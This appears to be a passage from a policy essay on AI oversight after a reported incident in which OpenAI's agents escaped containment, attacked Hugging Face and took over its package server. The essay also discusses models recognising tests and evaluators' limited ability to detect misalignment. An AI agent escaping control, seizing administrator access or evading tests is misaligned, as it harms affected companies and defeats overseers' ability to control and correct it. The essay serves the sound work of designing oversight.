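When the clock starts matters more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. The shorter deadline would have helped in late June and early July. But neither would have made much difference if the clock started only when OpenAI connected its tests to the attack, which Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates to 20 July.

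New York's wording is better for this reason. On 5 July, when staff still knew only part of what had happened, OpenAI could have argued under California's wording that it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident. Under New York's wording, it would have been harder for OpenAI to argue that it lacked the facts for a reasonable belief.

Even a prompt report would have helped only if somebody acted on it. The reporting section of SB 53, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, requires officials to review reports and lets them pass the reports to other parts of government. It gives them no power to stop a test and doesn't mention warning a company under attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* describes how long Hugging Face waited to learn who was responsible. A duty to warn affected companies would have shortened that wait once OpenAI knew it was responsible,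 whereas a report to California officials might not have.

Toner's quarterly tests would instead have followed the calendar. If they fell on the first day of each quarter, OpenAI would have tested its research model on 1 July, six days before it launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Officials would have learned that the company had an unreleased model with dangerous hacking skills. But they wouldn't have learned that agents were already taking over the package server unless the testers also checked the server's logs. The test might also have given the model another chance to escape.

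Quarterly tests also leave long gaps. A model that became available on 2 July would not have its first test for 91 days, and the agents gained administrator powers at Hugging Face less than a week after regaining internet access. A better rule would also require a test before a company starts using a new model widely. OpenAI has adopted part of this for its Astra model, saying in a policy statement published after the hack that Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation before "broader internal deployment".

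Graded containment would probably have changed more than any of the three rules. A standard for testing a model's full hacking ability, with its filters off, could have required a separate password for every agent and banned shared servers where agents could leave messages. It could also have required staff to halt the test after the 27 June alert until they had explained it. These are ordinary precautions, and OpenAI didn't take them. Writing such a standard would take expertise, but an inspector could check whether a company was following it without working out a model's goals.

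### Outsiders inside the companies

AI companies have voluntarily begun to try something like resident examination. Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators", on 15 October 2026, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. In mid-November, OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

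| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company lets them in | The law requires it | It chose to | It chose to |
| What they can examine | The bank's records and operations | Much of what an employee can see | Whatever falls within an agreed scope |
| Who learns the results | Mainly the regulator and the bank | The public, after narrow redactions | The public, after redactions and possible delays |
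| Power to order changes | Yes, through the regulator | No | No |

These arrangements are better for the public than bank examination in one way. Bank regulators keep most of their findings confidential, but Anthropic can't veto what METR's staff publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The main weakness is that the companies decide whom to invite and what to let them study. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but said almost nothing about OpenAI's "organizational failures". A regulator would want to know about exactly those failures. METR has also asked for more access than its staff had in August. It wants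 outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder.

METR now works inside both companies, which lets it compare them. But anything METR tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both, so it helps that OpenAI also chose three other organisations. A law could go further and let a regulator, instead of the company, choose the examiners and set their scope.

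Legal authority wouldn't be enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, and the Fed's own review concluded that they had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems. Examiners at an AI company would need to know in advance which findings were serious enough to stop a training run or a test, and who could give the order.

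### What METR could tell about Anthropic

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review that gives a better idea of how much outsiders can detect. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wasn't confident that the methods behind the report would detect a higher risk.

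The review is good evidence that access to unpublished material helps outside reviewers. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

It is less encouraging about misalignment itself. A company that is safe because its models are weak will become less safe as they improve, even if its safeguards stay as good as they are now. METR's agreement with Anthropic was a judgement about July 2026, so it deserves less weight with every new model.

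This is the best support for the objection that tests may miss what matters. Standard alignment tests had also missed the damage in the model that Anthropic deliberately corrupted. If a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous tendency, and a test would reveal it half the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 5.3%. A clean result from a test that caught 95% of cases would lower it to about 0.6%. A regulator who treated the first result like the second would give the public false reassurance.

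This objection applies to Toner's proposal to repeat the existing tests more often, since a model that can recognise a test in January will probably recognise it again in April. Repeating the tests would still help with dangerous abilities, such as hacking, which are easier to measure than intentions. It would not help with a tendency that nobody knows how to look for.

Even without such tests, examiners can check whether a company reads its agents' logs, whether staff respond to alerts and whether an agent can reach the internet when it isn't supposed to. In the Hugging Face case, those checks would have revealed serious problems weeks before the attack, whatever the models' intentions were. For now, outsiders can catch a careless company more easily than a deceptive model, and governments should write the first rules with that in mind.

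### Who would do the inspecting

Governments have few people who can judge this work, and AI companies can pay those people much more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 12 co-authors on how California should put SB 53 into practice, says the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The report's own contributors illustrate the difficulty. One author has since gone to work for the state office that receives SB 53 reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

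Outside money and staff can help an oversight agency. New York's new AI office will charge developers fees to pay for oversight, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, so its budget won't depend entirely on the legislature. Auditors could do much of the detailed work, as Toner suggested in 2024, while a small government team licenses them and checks a sample of their reports. The auditors would need protection from their clients, though, because a strict auditor risks losing business if companies can choose and pay their own.

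The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit skilled testers when it makes this a priority. But keeping a team inside every leading company all year takes more people than testing a model for a few weeks. Governments could start with the handful of companies that train the most capable models, which are the ones Toner wants them to focus on.

SB 53's early record suggests that hiring people to enforce AI laws deserves as much attention as drafting them. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If a state can't tell whether companies are obeying a disclosure law, it isn't ready to inspect their training runs.

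### Whether rules would protect the largest companies

OpenAI opposed California's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Toner identified much the same gap in coverage. Fortune (2026) reports a critic's complaint that a stronger law would build a regulatory "moat" around OpenAI.

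The critic's worry is reasonable, because compliance often costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. A $5 million annual audit would cost 1% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but only 0.05% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The thresholds deal with part of the problem, because a start-up below them avoids the most expensive duties. The type of rule matters more, because a licence lets officials keep a newcomer out of the market, while a duty to report incidents only makes it tell them what went wrong.

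Support for disclosure also extends well beyond the companies that might benefit if regulation kept out competitors. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, concludes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Toner similarly warned the House against a fixed checklist that a government committee draws up and never revises.

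The exemptions could also leave dangerous models uncovered. SB 53 itself acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. That could happen soon, given how quickly open-weight models caught up in hacking during 2026. Rules for the largest companies would then have to expand as dangerous abilities became cheaper, and each expansion would strengthen the worry about small companies.

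### China

Opponents of regulation often treat the fact that American rules don't bind Chinese developers as a decisive objection. Toner has answered them at three congressional hearings. In 2024 she told senators that China was far from overtaking the United States and was already imposing its own AI rules. In 2025 she added that regulation needn't slow American companies and could help them by making customers trust their products. She thought export controls on advanced chips did more to protect the American lead, and pointed out that the head of DeepSeek had named access to computing power as the company's main constraint. According to CSET (2026), she told Senator Josh Hawley in April 2026 that, as things stood, the winner of a race between the two countries "is the AI".

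Her answer works better for incident reports and resident examiners, which take up some staff time but don't stop anyone from training a model, than for rules that make companies wait. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. If the American lead in hacking is only about five months, a compulsory two-week pause would use up roughly a tenth of it. That seems worth losing to avoid another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but a series of such pauses would add up.

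The harder problem is that no American inspector can examine an unreleased model in Beijing. A loss of control could begin there even if every American company followed Toner's advice. Better American rules would do little to prevent that, but they could make an international agreement easier to reach. Any deal to slow AI development would need inspectors who can tell what a company is doing without stealing its secrets, and nobody has much experience of doing that yet. The six METR staff at Anthropic are among the first people to try.
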